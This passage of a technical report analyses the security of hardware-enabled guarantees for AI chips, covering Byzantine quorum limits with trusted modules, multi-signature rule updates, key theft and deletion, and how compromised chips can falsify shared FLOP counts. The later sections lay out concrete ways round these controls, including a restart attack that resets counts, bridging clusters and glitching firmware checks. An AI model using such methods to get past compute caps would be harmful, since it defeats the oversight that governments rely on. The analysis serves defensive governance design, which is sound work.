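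With modules, two quorums need to share only one server, even if it is a liar, because it cannot get two conflicting votes accepted. The condition becomes 2q − n ≥ 1. Substituting q = n − f gives 2(n − f) − n ≥ 1, or n ≥ 2f + 1. A network of 100 servers can then tolerate 49 liars with a quorum of 51, even if messages are late.

With modules and a larger quorum of 67, integrity holds with up to 66 lying servers, because every quorum still includes an honest one. That matches the limit for a synchronous network, but the modules do not require a known delay.

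### Signatures that anyone can check

Clement, Junqueira and colleagues proved in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (2012) that when messages can be delayed indefinitely, a module that prevents equivocation does not raise the limit by itself. The old limit of n ≥ 3f + 1 still applies unless nodes can also pass on proof of what they heard.

The proof relies on a device telling everyone the same lie. Suppose an honest sender tells everyone "keep", but B falsely reports that the sender said "delete". B's module signs this report like any other because B gives everyone the same report. The sender's messages to C are slow, so C hears only from B. C cannot wait indefinitely, because the sender might have said "delete" and then crashed after B acted on it. C therefore records "delete" while the sender records "keep".

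B could not do this if it had to show C the sender's own signature. Some systems instead authenticate messages with a check code that only the two parties sharing a secret can verify, so C could not check a code the sender had made for B. A digital signature is transferable, meaning anyone with the public key can check it. Signatures without modules are also not enough, as the three-group proof by Dwork and colleagues shows. With both signatures and modules, Clement and colleagues can convert any protocol that survives f crashes into one that survives f liars, with no extra nodes or messages, though the messages become much longer.

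### Stalled replies, reset counters and speed

In *Dissecting BFT Consensus*, Gupta, Rahnama and colleagues (2023) argue that designs with 2f + 1 servers rely too much on their modules, and raise three objections. Bessani and colleagues, three of whom helped design MinBFT, wrote their paper in reply.

The first objection concerns availability. When four of seven servers approve a change, three of the four may be compromised. The honest one carries out the change, but the requester needs four matching replies and may never get them. Bessani and colleagues accept that this can happen and note that some protocols with 3f + 1 servers have the same problem. They propose that each server that reaches a decision forward it to the others with proof. They calculate that with 61 servers, tolerating 30 faults and handling requests in batches of 500, this adds 5% to the number of messages. For 256-byte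 requests, it adds 89% to the bandwidth unless the servers compress the signatures.

The second objection, that a device's owner might be able to roll back the counter, is more serious for governed chips. A counter prevents equivocation only if it never goes back. Many of these protocols run their module in Intel's SGX, a protected area inside an ordinary processor, and SGX has no secure permanent storage of its own. If the owner can restart the module from an old saved state, the counter reissues numbers it has already used. Some hardware counters survive a restart, but Gupta and colleagues put the delay at tens of milliseconds per use.

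Bessani and colleagues reply that the module doesn't need to save anything. If the counter and the signing secret exist only in protected memory, a restart erases both, the module can no longer sign, and its server counts as one of the f faulty ones. A rollback attempt can then reduce availability but not compromise integrity. A power cut that hit more than f servers would halt the register, and an operator would have to set it up again.

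For planned restarts, one proposal is that an administrator take a snapshot of the counter and reinstall it afterwards. This works for a bank that runs all its own servers. But in a register shared by rival states, the administrator works for a state that might cheat, and could reinstall an older snapshot. It would be safer to treat planned restarts as faults too, and to have the other states approve a new module key before the server rejoins.

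The third objection is that the module slows decisions, because each message has to wait for it to issue the next number. Gupta and colleagues return to 3f + 1 servers and use only the leader's module, once per request. In their tests with 97 servers, this handled up to 185% more requests than the protocols with 2f + 1. Bessani and colleagues answer that a server can run several modules in parallel, and they doubt that the comparison was fair. The dispute matters more for busy databases than for a register of keys.

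### When some of the modules are broken

The 2f + 1 figure assumes that every module works, including those inside faulty servers. If t of the f faulty servers also have broken modules, those t servers can equivocate. A server whose module key an attacker has copied counts toward both f and t, even if its owner is honest, because the attacker can vote in its name.

The overlap between two quorums must now include at least one server whose module still works. It therefore needs t + 1 members, so 2q − n ≥ t + 1. With q = n − f, this becomes

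n ≥ 2f + t + 1.

If none of the f faulty servers can equivocate (t = 0), the network needs 2f + 1 servers. If all of them can (t = f), it needs 3f + 1, the same as without the modules.

With n = 100 and f = 40, the quorum is 60 and t can be at most 100 − 80 − 1 = 19. If 20 modules were broken, their servers could vote for both of two conflicting decisions. The other 80 servers could split evenly, giving each decision 40 + 20 = 60 votes. With 19 broken modules, each decision would need 41 other votes, or 82 in total, and only 81 servers remain.

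| Faulty servers out of 100 (f) | Quorum | Broken modules tolerated among them (t) |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 67 | 33 |
| 35 | 65 | 29 |
| 40 | 60 | 19 |
| 45 | 55 | 9 |
| 49 | 51 | 1 |

Each additional faulty server reduces the number of broken modules that the network can tolerate by two.

UpRight, which Allen Clement and a different group of colleagues presented in 2009, has a limit of the same form, n ≥ 2u + r + 1. Here u is the number of failures of any kind under which the system keeps working, and r is the number of nodes that may do something wrong rather than just fail to act. With u = 40 and r = 19, UpRight also needs 100 nodes. But the other 21 failures in UpRight are omissions, whereas a faulty server with a working module can still send the same false message to every receiver. The two formulas are therefore equivalent only if signatures and the receivers' own checks expose such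 messages. A full protocol would also need a safe way to replace a leader, which this count does not cover.

MinBFT is most fragile when it runs on the fewest servers possible for the number of faults it must tolerate. With seven servers, its quorum is four, and two quorums may share only one server. If the leader's module is broken, the leader can send "keep" to three honest servers and "delete" to the other three under the same number. Each group then has four votes including the leader's, so one compromised server can split the register. Ordinary PBFT on seven servers, with a quorum of five and no modules, would tolerate two compromised servers.

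The seven states would do better to fit the modules and keep the quorum of five, so that the register does not depend on every module being sound. Integrity would then hold with up to four faulty servers, provided that at most two of them had broken modules. The register would still be available with two silent servers.

The formula also assumes that breaking one module breaks only that one. Veronese and colleagues describe a version of their module that uses shared secrets instead of digital signatures. Each module stores the secrets of all the others so that it can check their messages, so anyone who extracted one module's secrets could forge messages from every module, including those in honest servers. With digital signatures, a module stores only its own private key, so extracting it would not let an attacker forge messages from the others.

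### How hard the modules are to break

Chun and colleagues thought in 2007 that only extremely expensive physical attacks could defeat a tamper-resistant module, and that such attacks were unrealistic in most practical situations. Veronese and colleagues were more cautious, conceding that their module adds a point of failure and that this is a disadvantage where an attacker has physical access to a server.

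Attestation on ordinary commercial processors is much cheaper to defeat. *Battering RAM* (2025), by a team including researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, defeated the protections of Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP with equipment costing about $50. *TEE.fail* (2025), by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, attacked newer servers, including those with Intel's TDX, and recovered keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs depends partly on the processor beside the GPU, so it was affected too.

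The attacks in *TEE.fail* required physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which an owner has. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind.

This is weaker evidence against a purpose-built module. The commercial features mainly protect a customer's data from other software on a rented machine, whereas a tamper-responsive enclosure would be designed to erase its keys when someone opened it. But Petrie and Aarne expect nation-state attackers to get past today's best enclosures, and a state would need to open only the one module in its own register server. It could spend years preparing to open that module, while an attack on thousands of chips has to be cheap enough to repeat.

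### Trusting the part in question

The higher limit holds only if some attackers can take over a server but can't break its module. Chun and colleagues distinguish an outsider who takes over the server's software while its owner remains honest from a malicious owner. They list five places to put a module, from a service run by a trusted provider, through several forms of software isolation, to dedicated hardware. All five work against the outsider, but only the trusted provider's service and the dedicated hardware work against the owner.

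Tamper-resistant hardware does help against outsiders. A hacker who breaks into several states' servers over the network would probably leave t at zero, in which case 100 servers would tolerate 49 such break-ins.

The argument that tamper-resistant modules raise the limit is close to circular when the attackers own the devices. The number of compromised devices a network can tolerate matters because some states may open enclosures and extract keys. A state that can do that to its chips can probably do it to the module in its own server too. A planner should therefore set t = f for hostile states, which gives the one-third limit again. If all the modules came from one maker, a single flaw could let outsiders raise t to f as well.

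Evidence that the modules are sound would have to come from outside the vote. Bessani and colleagues require a separate validation process before anyone treats a component as trusted. Rival laboratories could, for example, test randomly chosen modules to destruction. The validation would also have to be repeated. Chun, Maniatis and colleagues observe in *Tiered Fault Tolerance for Long-Term Integrity* (2009) that long-lived services inevitably exceed their fault limits at some point. A copied module key remains useful until the other states revoke it, so without regular replacement t can only grow.

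The separate service might partly solve this problem. Chun and colleagues think it could suit applications with few requests, such as certificate authorities, which vouch for public keys much as a register of chip keys would. State A's counter could run in a building that belongs to state B. A would then need B's help to equivocate, rather than just opening a box of its own. But B could silence A's server by refusing to number its messages. With seven servers and a quorum of five, the network can tolerate two silent servers, and B could use up that allowance by withdrawing its own server and silencing A's.

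## How many signing keys must an attacker hold to change or block the rules?

The servers that keep the register of chip keys may have to vote, but flexHEG chips only check that enough of the named parties have signed each new version of the rules. An attacker who wants to change the rules therefore needs signing keys, not chips. The number of keys needed depends on whether the attacker wants to pass a rule, block one, or get two contradictory rules approved at the same time.

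### How a chip checks an update

Each guarantee processor stores a list of authorised signers, their public keys, and the number of signatures it requires, k. When the chip's owner loads an update, the processor follows the steps that Petrie and Aarne set out in pseudocode:

1. It computes a hash of the update file.
2. It goes through the attached signatures and skips any from a signer who is not on the list or whose signature it has already counted.
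3. It checks each remaining signature against the hash and the signer's public key.
4. It accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures.

The processor exchanges no messages with other chips during this check and cannot detect whether the same parties have also signed something else. Even if an attacker controlled nine-tenths of the chips in the network, the rest would still require the same k signatures.

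An update can also change the list of signers, so an attacker who obtains k keys even once could replace everyone else's keys with its own. Chips that installed that update would reject anything the honest states signed. The interim report *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) left open what should happen after someone steals or deletes a key, and what follows from letting updates change who can vote. Different kinds of update can require different numbers of signatures, but changing the list should require at least as many as any other update. If a new rule needed five signatures but a new list needed only four, four keyholders could rewrite the list and then pass any rule they liked.

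### Expiry, rollback and the baseline ruleset

Expiring licences can force owners to install updates. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the flexHEG study, build the expiry into the update itself. They suggest a lifetime of three months, or perhaps one month for the earliest versions, so that bug fixes reach every chip quickly. An expired update affects a chip in the same way as a lapsed licence. The device tracks time with an internal clock. A counter of processor cycles could replace the clock, but an owner could then secretly leave a chip idle to save its cycles for later.

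Rollback protection stops an owner from going back to older rules. The processor keeps a version number in secure memory and refuses firmware with a lower one. Without this protection, an owner could install the latest rules, send an attestation as proof, and then return to the old ones.

But rollback protection gives states a reason to delay updates. Aarne and Petrie point out that one state could put off a restrictive update until the others had installed it, and would then be the only one still able to do what the update forbids. With a three-month lifetime, this advantage could last nearly three months. Shorter lifetimes would reduce it, but they would also create more work for owners, and a refusal to sign the next update would shut chips down sooner.

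The baseline ruleset is the only ruleset that no number of keys can take away. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. Mistakes in it are also permanent, since nobody can force owners to install a correction, even for a security flaw. It is also hard to choose how much the baseline should allow, because a generous one leaves little for the other rules to control and a very strict one is almost the same as having none.

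States could also sign particular workloads as permanently safe, such as running a specific model with its safeguards in place. Petrie and colleagues warn that a model's dangers may become clear only long after its release, and that a state that could approve its own workloads could undermine the international rules. Because nobody can withdraw such an approval, it should probably require more signatures than an ordinary update, which the signers can replace three months later.

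A ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive, would protect owners further. Aarne and Petrie note that it needs no special hardware, because if updates are voluntary, owners will install only those that give them more freedom. An attacker with k keys could then loosen the rules but not tighten them. The honest states could not tighten them either, even if new evidence of danger appeared.

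### Three thresholds

Suppose that n parties each hold one key and that an update needs k signatures.

To force a rule through, an attacker needs k keys. No honest party has to agree.

To block a rule, n − k + 1 parties must refuse to sign, which leaves k − 1 signers, one fewer than the k needed.

Two conflicting rules can both be approved only if at least 2k − n parties sign both, by the same overlap argument that sets the integrity limit for voting servers. Honest parties sign only one update for each version number, so any party that signs both must be dishonest, or someone else must hold its key.

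With seven states and a threshold of five, an attacker needs five keys to pass a rule alone, three to block one, and three to get two conflicting rules signed. Suppose two drafts of version 12 are in circulation, one capping training runs at 10^26 FLOP and the other at 10^27. States A and B sign the lower cap, C and D sign the higher one, and E, F and G secretly sign both. Each draft then has five valid signatures. Chips that install one draft will reject any lower version, but the signature check does not detect that the other draft exists. If only two states were dishonest, each draft would need three honest signatures, which would take six honest states because each signs only one draft, and there are only five.

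If seven states hold one key each and a rule change needs four signatures, an attacker needs four keys to change the rules, four to block a change, and one to get two conflicting drafts approved. In the last case, three honest states could sign each draft, and the attacker could sign both with the seventh key.

| Signatures required | Keys to force a rule | Refusals to block a rule | Double signers for two conflicting rules |
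|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 of 7 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 |

The number of keys needed to force a rule change and the number needed to block one always add up to n + 1, so making changes harder to force also makes them easier to block.

Blocking a decision takes n − k + 1 votes, one more than the n − k that Aarne and Petrie give. In a five-of-seven scheme, if two states refuse to sign, the other five can still approve the decision. Aarne and Petrie do give the right count in their example of three blocs with a majority rule, where they say two blocs would have to collude to block a decision.

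The difference matters when states bargain over votes, as they might if large states had more votes than small ones. Suppose two large states have three votes each, four small states have one each, and a rule needs eight of the ten votes. A large state can block any rule alone, but it could not if it had only n − k = 2 votes. Weighted votes also reduce the number of governments an attacker has to control. An attacker could force a rule through with four of the six keys, and the two large states could get conflicting rules approved by signing both, if the small states split evenly between them.

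The conflict threshold depends on honest parties never signing two drafts with the same version number, but Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode does not enforce that. A state could sign one draft in good faith, then sign a revised draft with the same version number, and both signatures would remain valid. Double signing is also hard to disprove. Petrie and Aarne think that proving a party did not sign something would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains its key.

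As one remedy, Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's key inside a guarantee processor that gives every update a serial number and will not sign two conflicting updates. Like the counter modules for voting servers, this fails against a state that can open its own module.

### Stealing keys and destroying them

To block a rule in a five-of-seven scheme, an attacker must destroy three keys or control the governments that hold them. Copying three keys would let the attacker sign with them but would not block the rule, because the rightful owners could still sign too.

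*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* lists stealing and deleting signing keys as separate attacks. Theft would let an attacker issue unlimited licences, while deleting every key would disable the chips permanently. To guard against deletion, the paper recommends encrypted backups in several countries or regions, and to guard against theft, it recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate. But each backup is another copy that someone could steal.

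In that design, the public keys that check licences are built into the chip's circuitry. An attacker who takes a chip apart finds no secret that would help forge a licence. But the public keys in existing chips cannot be replaced, even if someone steals the matching private keys. The paper therefore suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, to limit how many chips one theft affects. FlexHEG's list of signers can be updated, so the honest states can replace a stolen key if they act before the attacker has k keys.

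### Who should hold the keys?

Many proposals depend on someone's power to authorise or disable chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed international agreements, six of which include a kill-switch, offline licensing, or approval by an authority before training. The paper does not cover the institutions that would run such an agreement.

Aarne and Petrie offer the most detailed answer. In their basic configuration, a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must all sign any change to the rules. If they cannot agree, a smaller number, such as a majority, can extend the lifetime of the current rules. Smaller states could join as a bloc that acts as one approver.

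The main reason to require unanimity is to prevent abuse. If every approver has a veto, no group can use the rules to pursue its own political goals. But a restriction then passes only if all the approvers think the danger justifies it, so the approver most willing to take risks determines how cautious the whole system is. Adding approvers strengthens the protection against abuse, but it also slows decisions and makes it more likely that one of them has a high tolerance for risk.

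The power to extend the current rules prevents a single approver from shutting everyone down. Without it, any state could let the rules expire and demand concessions in return for its signature. But it also creates a new way to cheat, because once every approver has signed a stricter update, some of them could secretly extend the old rules and keep using them in their own data centres.

The same overlap argument gives the number of cheats this takes. If a change needs signatures from k₁ of n approvers and an extension needs k₂, at least k₁ + k₂ − n approvers must have signed both. With seven approvers, unanimous changes and majority extensions, the minimum is 7 + 4 − 7 = 4. If any one approver could extend the rules, it would be 7 + 1 − 7 = 1.

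| Rule for seven states | Keys to force a change | Refusals to block a change | Refusals to shut down all chips | Double signers to run old and new rules side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sign changes, no extensions | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| All sign changes, any four extend | 7 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| All sign changes, any one extends | 7 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Any five sign changes or extensions | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

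Aarne and Petrie also consider having chips attest to which version they are running, so that other states would notice an old version. But a cheating state could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit when it had moved them to a secret data centre. Refusing licences to missing chips would help only if enough of the states issuing licences were honest.

They even consider giving every approver the power to shut the system down, as in the table's first row. Supporters could argue that AI development with global consequences should require the consent of every major party. This option would be easier to accept if a veto stopped only research and development, while chips running existing models continued under the baseline ruleset.

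The main alternative to unanimity is a supermajority vote, in which some large companies might also get a vote. A single state could then no longer block a necessary restriction, but the other states could combine against that state. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one country, perhaps to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. They expect major states to insist on enough votes for a veto, which would bring the scheme close to unanimity again. States might still accept a supermajority as a protection against concentrated power if each was unsure whether it would ever be outvoted. A baseline ruleset would also make losing a vote less damaging, though Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

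For operating licences, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough. An owner would then lose the use of its chips only if all of those states refused to sign. This protects owners well against political pressure, but a thief with one state's key could keep any number of chips running. Petrie and colleagues also describe requiring all or most of a group of governments to sign each licence. That would suit permission for an unusually large training run, where a wrong approval does more harm than a delay.

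Requiring unanimity for rule changes and a majority for extensions looks like the strongest of these schemes against theft and blackmail, because an attacker needs seven keys to rewrite the rules and four refusals to shut down everyone's chips. But any one state can then block a tightening of the rules, even an urgent one. A five-of-seven scheme handles urgent changes better but lets three states shut down everyone's chips, unless extensions need fewer signatures.

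### Splitting a key among several holders

So far each state has held one whole key. Threshold signatures instead split a single key into N shares. Any T holders can sign together, but fewer than T shares reveal nothing about the key. According to *TALUS* (2026), which proposes such a scheme, organisations that issue certificates or manage a company's keys often need threshold signing. A threshold signature can look like an ordinary one, so the chip's checking software need not change.

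Seven states could share one key in this way and require five of them to sign. An attacker would still need five shares to force a rule, and three states could still block a rule by refusing to sign. But a chip would receive a single signature that didn't show which states had produced it, so double signing would be harder to trace. If one office created the whole key before dividing it, an attacker could also steal the whole key from that office. Separate signatures seem better for rival states, especially because flexHEG chips can already count them.

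Threshold signatures would be more useful inside each state. Suppose each of the seven states splits its key among five offices, any three of which can sign. An attacker would then have to steal three shares from each of five states to force a rule through a five-of-seven scheme, or 15 shares rather than five keys. Blocking a rule by deletion would take the destruction of three shares in each of three states, or nine in total. Unlike backup copies, the shares protect against both theft and deletion. They do not restrain a dishonest government, which can order all five of its offices to sign. Aarne and Petrie similarly note that a state with several representatives, each with a separate vote, would have reason to make them vote together.

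Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG to use signatures that a quantum computer could not forge, but the keys for these are harder to split among several holders. In ML-DSA, the main American standard for such signatures, the signer checks each attempted signature with a test that depends on the secret key and discards those that fail. Holders of key shares must run this test together without revealing their shares. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) notes that one way around the problem produces signatures of about 17 kilobytes, roughly five times the normal size, which no longer fit the standard. *TALUS* reports that the schemes that do fit the standard need many rounds of messages to support more than a handful of holders.

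Neither limit should matter much to five offices that sign an update every few months. But the technology is less settled than ordinary signing. De Sclavis, Nardelli and Pedicini (2026) found in *Thresholding Post-Quantum Signatures* that most applications of threshold signatures still use signature types that quantum computers could break.

### What a compromised chip can do

An attacker who controls a chip can make it run rules that nobody signed. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which someone replaces the chip's firmware, then disturbs its power supply just as the chip checks the firmware's signature. If the chip has no protection against this, the check can wrongly succeed. The attack affects only that chip, so compromised chips can ignore the vote but cannot change its result.

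Compromised chips make a veto more dangerous. Aarne and Petrie imagine a state that secretly finds a way to break the restrictions on large numbers of chips, then refuses to sign any change to the rules. Other states' chips would stay restricted while its own ran freely. If every approver had to sign, the state could block changes alone. In a five-of-seven scheme, it would need two allies. If the approvers had no power to extend the current rules, it could also let them expire, which would disable its rivals' chips altogether. Aarne and Petrie think the possibility of this disadvantage could make many important states reject an agreement that relies on enforced rules.

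## What can one compromised chip do to a shared count of computation?

A compromised chip can distort a count that every chip in a cluster contributes to, though it cannot change a rule that enough states have signed. A cap on the size of a training run depends on such a count, because each chip does only a tiny part of the run. If 10,000 chips share a run of 10^26 FLOP evenly, each does 10^22. The chips have to add up their work over the network, and one chip's false figure can spread to the others. How far it spreads depends on how the owner has connected the chips and which chips hold which encryption keys.

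### How chips form an encrypted cluster

Before a flexHEG cluster starts work, its guarantee processors set up encrypted links. Petrie and Aarne describe seven steps:

1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which others, identifying each device by a unique ID.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the declaration and lists the devices to which it will send data.
3. It obtains the public keys of those devices.
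4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the hardware that encrypts its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each receiver's public key and sends it to that receiver.
6. Each receiver decrypts the session keys of the devices that will send to it. It can also check that someone has approved the link.
7. It loads those keys into the hardware that decrypts incoming data.

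The centrally approved and decentralised versions differ mainly in step 3. In the centrally approved version, each guarantee processor requests permission from an outside governance system, which returns the public keys and an approval certificate. The certificate can limit a link's bandwidth or how long it stays open, and receivers can check it in step 6. The decentralised version relies instead on a table stored on each device. It also works behind an air gap, but then nobody outside the data centre sees the cluster's layout.

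Some network switches add up data in transit to save time. They have to decrypt the data first, so they would need guarantee processors too, and an attacker could target the switches as well as the chips.

### One key for many receivers

AI chips often send the same data to many others, so each source uses a single session key for all its receivers. That key encrypts, decrypts and authenticates the data. A receiver can therefore create messages that the other receivers will accept as coming from the source.

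Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that an attacker who compromises one node can read or spoof the traffic of every source whose key that node holds. One compromised chip holds 999 other chips' keys if 1,000 chips all send data to one another, but only eight if each chip receives data from eight neighbours. To spoof a message, the attacker must also replace the real one on its way to the receiver, which is easy for an owner who controls the cables.

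As a remedy, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each source occasionally use its private key to sign a hash of the data it has sent. Receivers can check the hash against the data they received, and a compromised receiver cannot forge the signature because the private key never leaves the source. The protocol would have to handle lost packets carefully so that they don't look like tampering. The signatures don't stop a compromised node from reading the traffic, and they reveal spoofing only after it happens. If a source signs once a minute, receivers may work with false data for up to a minute before they can detect it.

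### Authenticating part of the traffic

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating all the traffic on an Nvidia H100's fast links to neighbouring chips would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's own. For guarantee processors without that much computing power, they describe a protocol that needs less computation because it leaves the data unencrypted and authenticates only about one block in N. Sender and receiver share a secret random seed that determines which blocks are authenticated. Every block carries what looks like an authentication tag, but most of the tags are fake. The receiver checks a random selection of the real ones.

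Suppose the sender authenticates one block in 100 and the receiver checks half of those, so that one block in 200 is checked. If an attacker alters m blocks scattered through the traffic, the probability of detection is roughly 1 − (1 − 1/200)^m. That is 0.5% for one altered block, 39% for 100 and over 99% for 1,000. The protocol is therefore likely to catch an owner who smuggles in large amounts of data, but not one who alters a single block. Petrie and Aarne suggest always authenticating the most important blocks, such as those that carry FLOP counts.

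These probabilities apply only to attackers outside the cluster. A compromised receiver has the key and the seed, so it can find the blocks that matter and forge their tags. The data is also unencrypted, so chips outside the declared group can read it, and the protocol therefore cannot limit the size of a cluster.

### How the running count works

When a chip joins a cluster, the owner turns it off long enough to erase its memory. Its guarantee processor then chooses a new session ID and sets its FLOP count to zero. From then on, it attaches its log to all the data it sends. When a receiver has two counts for the same chip, it keeps the higher one. Because a chip's count only rises, the higher count is the later one and already includes the lower.

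In a cluster of four chips, suppose A does 2,000 FLOP and sends its result to B and C. B and C each do 1,000 FLOP and send their results to D, which does another 500.

| Chip | Its log | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B | A 2,000; B 1,000 | 3,000 |
| C | A 2,000; C 1,000 | 3,000 |
| D | A 2,000; B 1,000; C 1,000; D 500 | 4,500 |

If each chip passed on only a running total, D would add 3,000 from B, 3,000 from C and its own 500 to get 6,500, counting A's work twice. Double counting also occurs when two chips send data back and forth. In Petrie and Aarne's example, a single total would record 5,000 FLOP for 3,000 FLOP of work.

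A log with a million sources takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips typically exchange. A chip sends its log before its data, so it could do further work after sending the log that influences later parts of the same transmission. Petrie and Aarne propose that the log include an allowance for this work, and that the guarantee processor halt the transmission if the chip exceeds it. The log can still miss work whose results the chip never sent, such as failed attempts at generating synthetic training data.

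If no auditor has vouched for data from outside the cluster, the guarantee processor could require proof that the data is at least, say, three months old. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP per run, an owner who wanted to reach 10^27 would need ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten restarts and 30 months.)

The count also depends on each guarantee processor measuring its own chip correctly. It could read the chip's performance counters, scan the code it runs or estimate the work from its power use. Recomputing a random sample of results would expose false ones. If 1% of them are false, 300 random checks will find at least one with a probability of about 95%. But a chip that returns correct results could also have done other work. And if an attacker controls the guarantee processor, the checks don't help, because the attacker can make it report that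 they all passed.

### What a lying chip can do to the count

Petrie and Aarne mention resetting a FLOP counter and adding bridge devices as possible attacks, but they do not work out how these would affect the shared count. The analysis here is this report's own.

The FLOP log works like a vector clock, a standard way of tracking which events in a network could have influenced which others. As *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains, each node keeps a number for every node and raises its own when it acts. When it receives a message, it compares its numbers with the sender's and keeps the higher one for each node. Vector clocks fail if nodes lie. *Byzantine Eventual Consistency and the Fundamental Limits of Peer-to-Peer Databases* (2020) gives an example in which a faulty node puts the same timestamp on two different messages, and two honest nodes wrongly conclude that they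 have received the same data. A lying chip could similarly do two jobs and report the figure for one.

A chip that under-reports its own work can hide at most that work, or 0.01% of the run if 10,000 chips share the run equally. It can hide far more by leaving out other chips' entries. In the example above, suppose B is compromised and reports neither A's work nor its own. D still receives A's entry from C, so D's total falls only from 4,500 to 3,500 FLOP. If C is also compromised and does the same, D's log contains only D's own 500 FLOP.

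A source's work stays in the count if its data reaches the output along at least one path on which every chip is honest. To hide the work, an attacker must therefore compromise at least one chip on every path. By Menger's theorem, the smallest number of chips that achieves this equals the largest number of paths from source to output that share no intermediate chip. (If the source sends data directly to the output chip, the attacker has to compromise one of those two.) This number depends on the wiring, which the owner usually chooses, and is unrelated to the one-third limit for voting networks. It can be one even in a cluster of a million chips. In the example, if A sent its result only to B, compromising B would be enough to hide A's work.

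The rule about honest paths also requires that nobody can forge messages between honest chips. If C sends data to both B and D using a shared session key, B holds that key and could, with the owner's help, replace the log that C sends to D with a shorter one. If every chip sends data to every other, one compromised chip could do this on every link, however many paths there are. To prevent this, each source would need to sign its log with its private key every time it sends it.

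Unsigned entries also let a compromised chip raise the count. Because receivers keep the higher figure, a false entry of 10^27 FLOP for an honest chip would spread to every chip downstream, and the true, lower figure could not replace it. Under a cap of 10^26, all those chips would stop working. An owner would have no reason to do this to its own cluster, but a rival state with a backdoor in one chip might.

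Receivers could reject impossible figures. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, so it could do no more than about 1.5 × 10^22 in 90 days. But a compromised chip could also report entries for chips that don't exist, and about 6,500 fake entries at that maximum would reach the cap. To prevent this, each chip would have to sign its own entry, and other chips would have to pass the signature on.

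| Lie | Effect | Do signed entries prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reporting its own work | Hides that chip's work | No |
| Leaving out other chips' entries | Hides all work that reaches the output only through the liar | No |
| Passing on an old entry | Hides work done since then | No |
| Inflating or inventing other chips' entries | Can halt honest work | Yes |
| Inflating its own entry | Can halt honest work | No, but they identify the liar |

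*Building a Verifiable Logical Clock for P2P Networks* (2024) likewise assumes that with signatures, a dishonest process can alter only its own entry in a vector clock. Even then, the process can put its own messages in a false order while following every rule for updating the clock.

Signatures would make the log much larger. A million conventional 64-byte signatures would add 64 megabytes, and a million quantum-resistant signatures of about 3.3 kilobytes each would add about 3.3 gigabytes. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate nodes could keep the log short by summarising the counts of whole groups, but a single compromised node would then control a whole group's count.

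These problems extend beyond flexHEG. *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems* (2026) cites a proof that when messages can take any length of time to arrive, no method using classical communication primitives can detect which Byzantine processes influenced one another. FlexHEG can avoid this limit only if its guarantee processors remain honest.

### Bridges and restarts

An owner can split a training run between two clusters by data parallelism, in which each cluster trains a full copy of the model on different data. The clusters regularly average their gradients, the calculated changes to the model. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could secretly pass averaged gradients between supposedly separate clusters. Where tampering is possible but costly, this would be much cheaper than compromising every chip. If one compromised chip belongs to both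 clusters and leaves out the other cluster's log, each cluster could record 9 × 10^25 FLOP and stay below a cap of 10^26, even though together they would have done 1.8 × 10^26.

One compromised chip could also defeat the count without a second cluster:

1. The cluster trains a model almost to the cap and sends it to the compromised chip.
2. The owner restarts all the honest chips, which choose new session IDs and set their counts to zero.
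3. The compromised chip sends the model back with a log that lists only itself.

The uncompromised chips then continue training the model as if it were new. The three-month delay for outside data does not apply, because the model came from a member of the cluster. Repeating this nine times would bring a training run to 10^27 FLOP.

Central approval of cluster layouts would help against both attacks. The governance system could refuse a layout in which one chip joins two large groups, and it would detect the same chips repeatedly forming new clusters. An attacker could get round the first check by using a hidden cable to join two clusters approved as separate, but this would take two compromised chips, one in each cluster, instead of one. Neither check is possible in the decentralised version.

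The bridge's bandwidth limits ordinary training more than low-communication training. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, produces about 1.34 terabytes of gradients per step, and they assume that a step takes around ten seconds. A fast network card that carries 800 gigabits a second would need about 13 seconds to send them. If the two clusters had to wait for this exchange at every step, they would train more slowly together than one would alone. But if they exchanged data only once every 500 steps, the delay would be negligible.

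The same bandwidth hardly slows the restart attack, which transfers the model only twice per restart. If honest chips accepted no more than 1 megabit a second from the compromised chip, sending back a 1.34-terabyte model would take about four months, roughly restoring the delay that Petrie and Aarne wanted for outside data. Ten compromised chips sharing the transfer would need only 12 days.

### Fixed sets

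Another approach is to make large clusters impossible without counting FLOP. Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed the "fixed set" in 2024, and O'Gara and colleagues describe how it would work. The manufacturer assembles a group of chips into a pod and authorises each chip to connect only to others in the pod. The chips can exchange data quickly within the pod but only very slowly with anything outside it. They test themselves for unauthorised changes and shut down if they find any. A broken chip is difficult to replace because the new one is not part of the original set.

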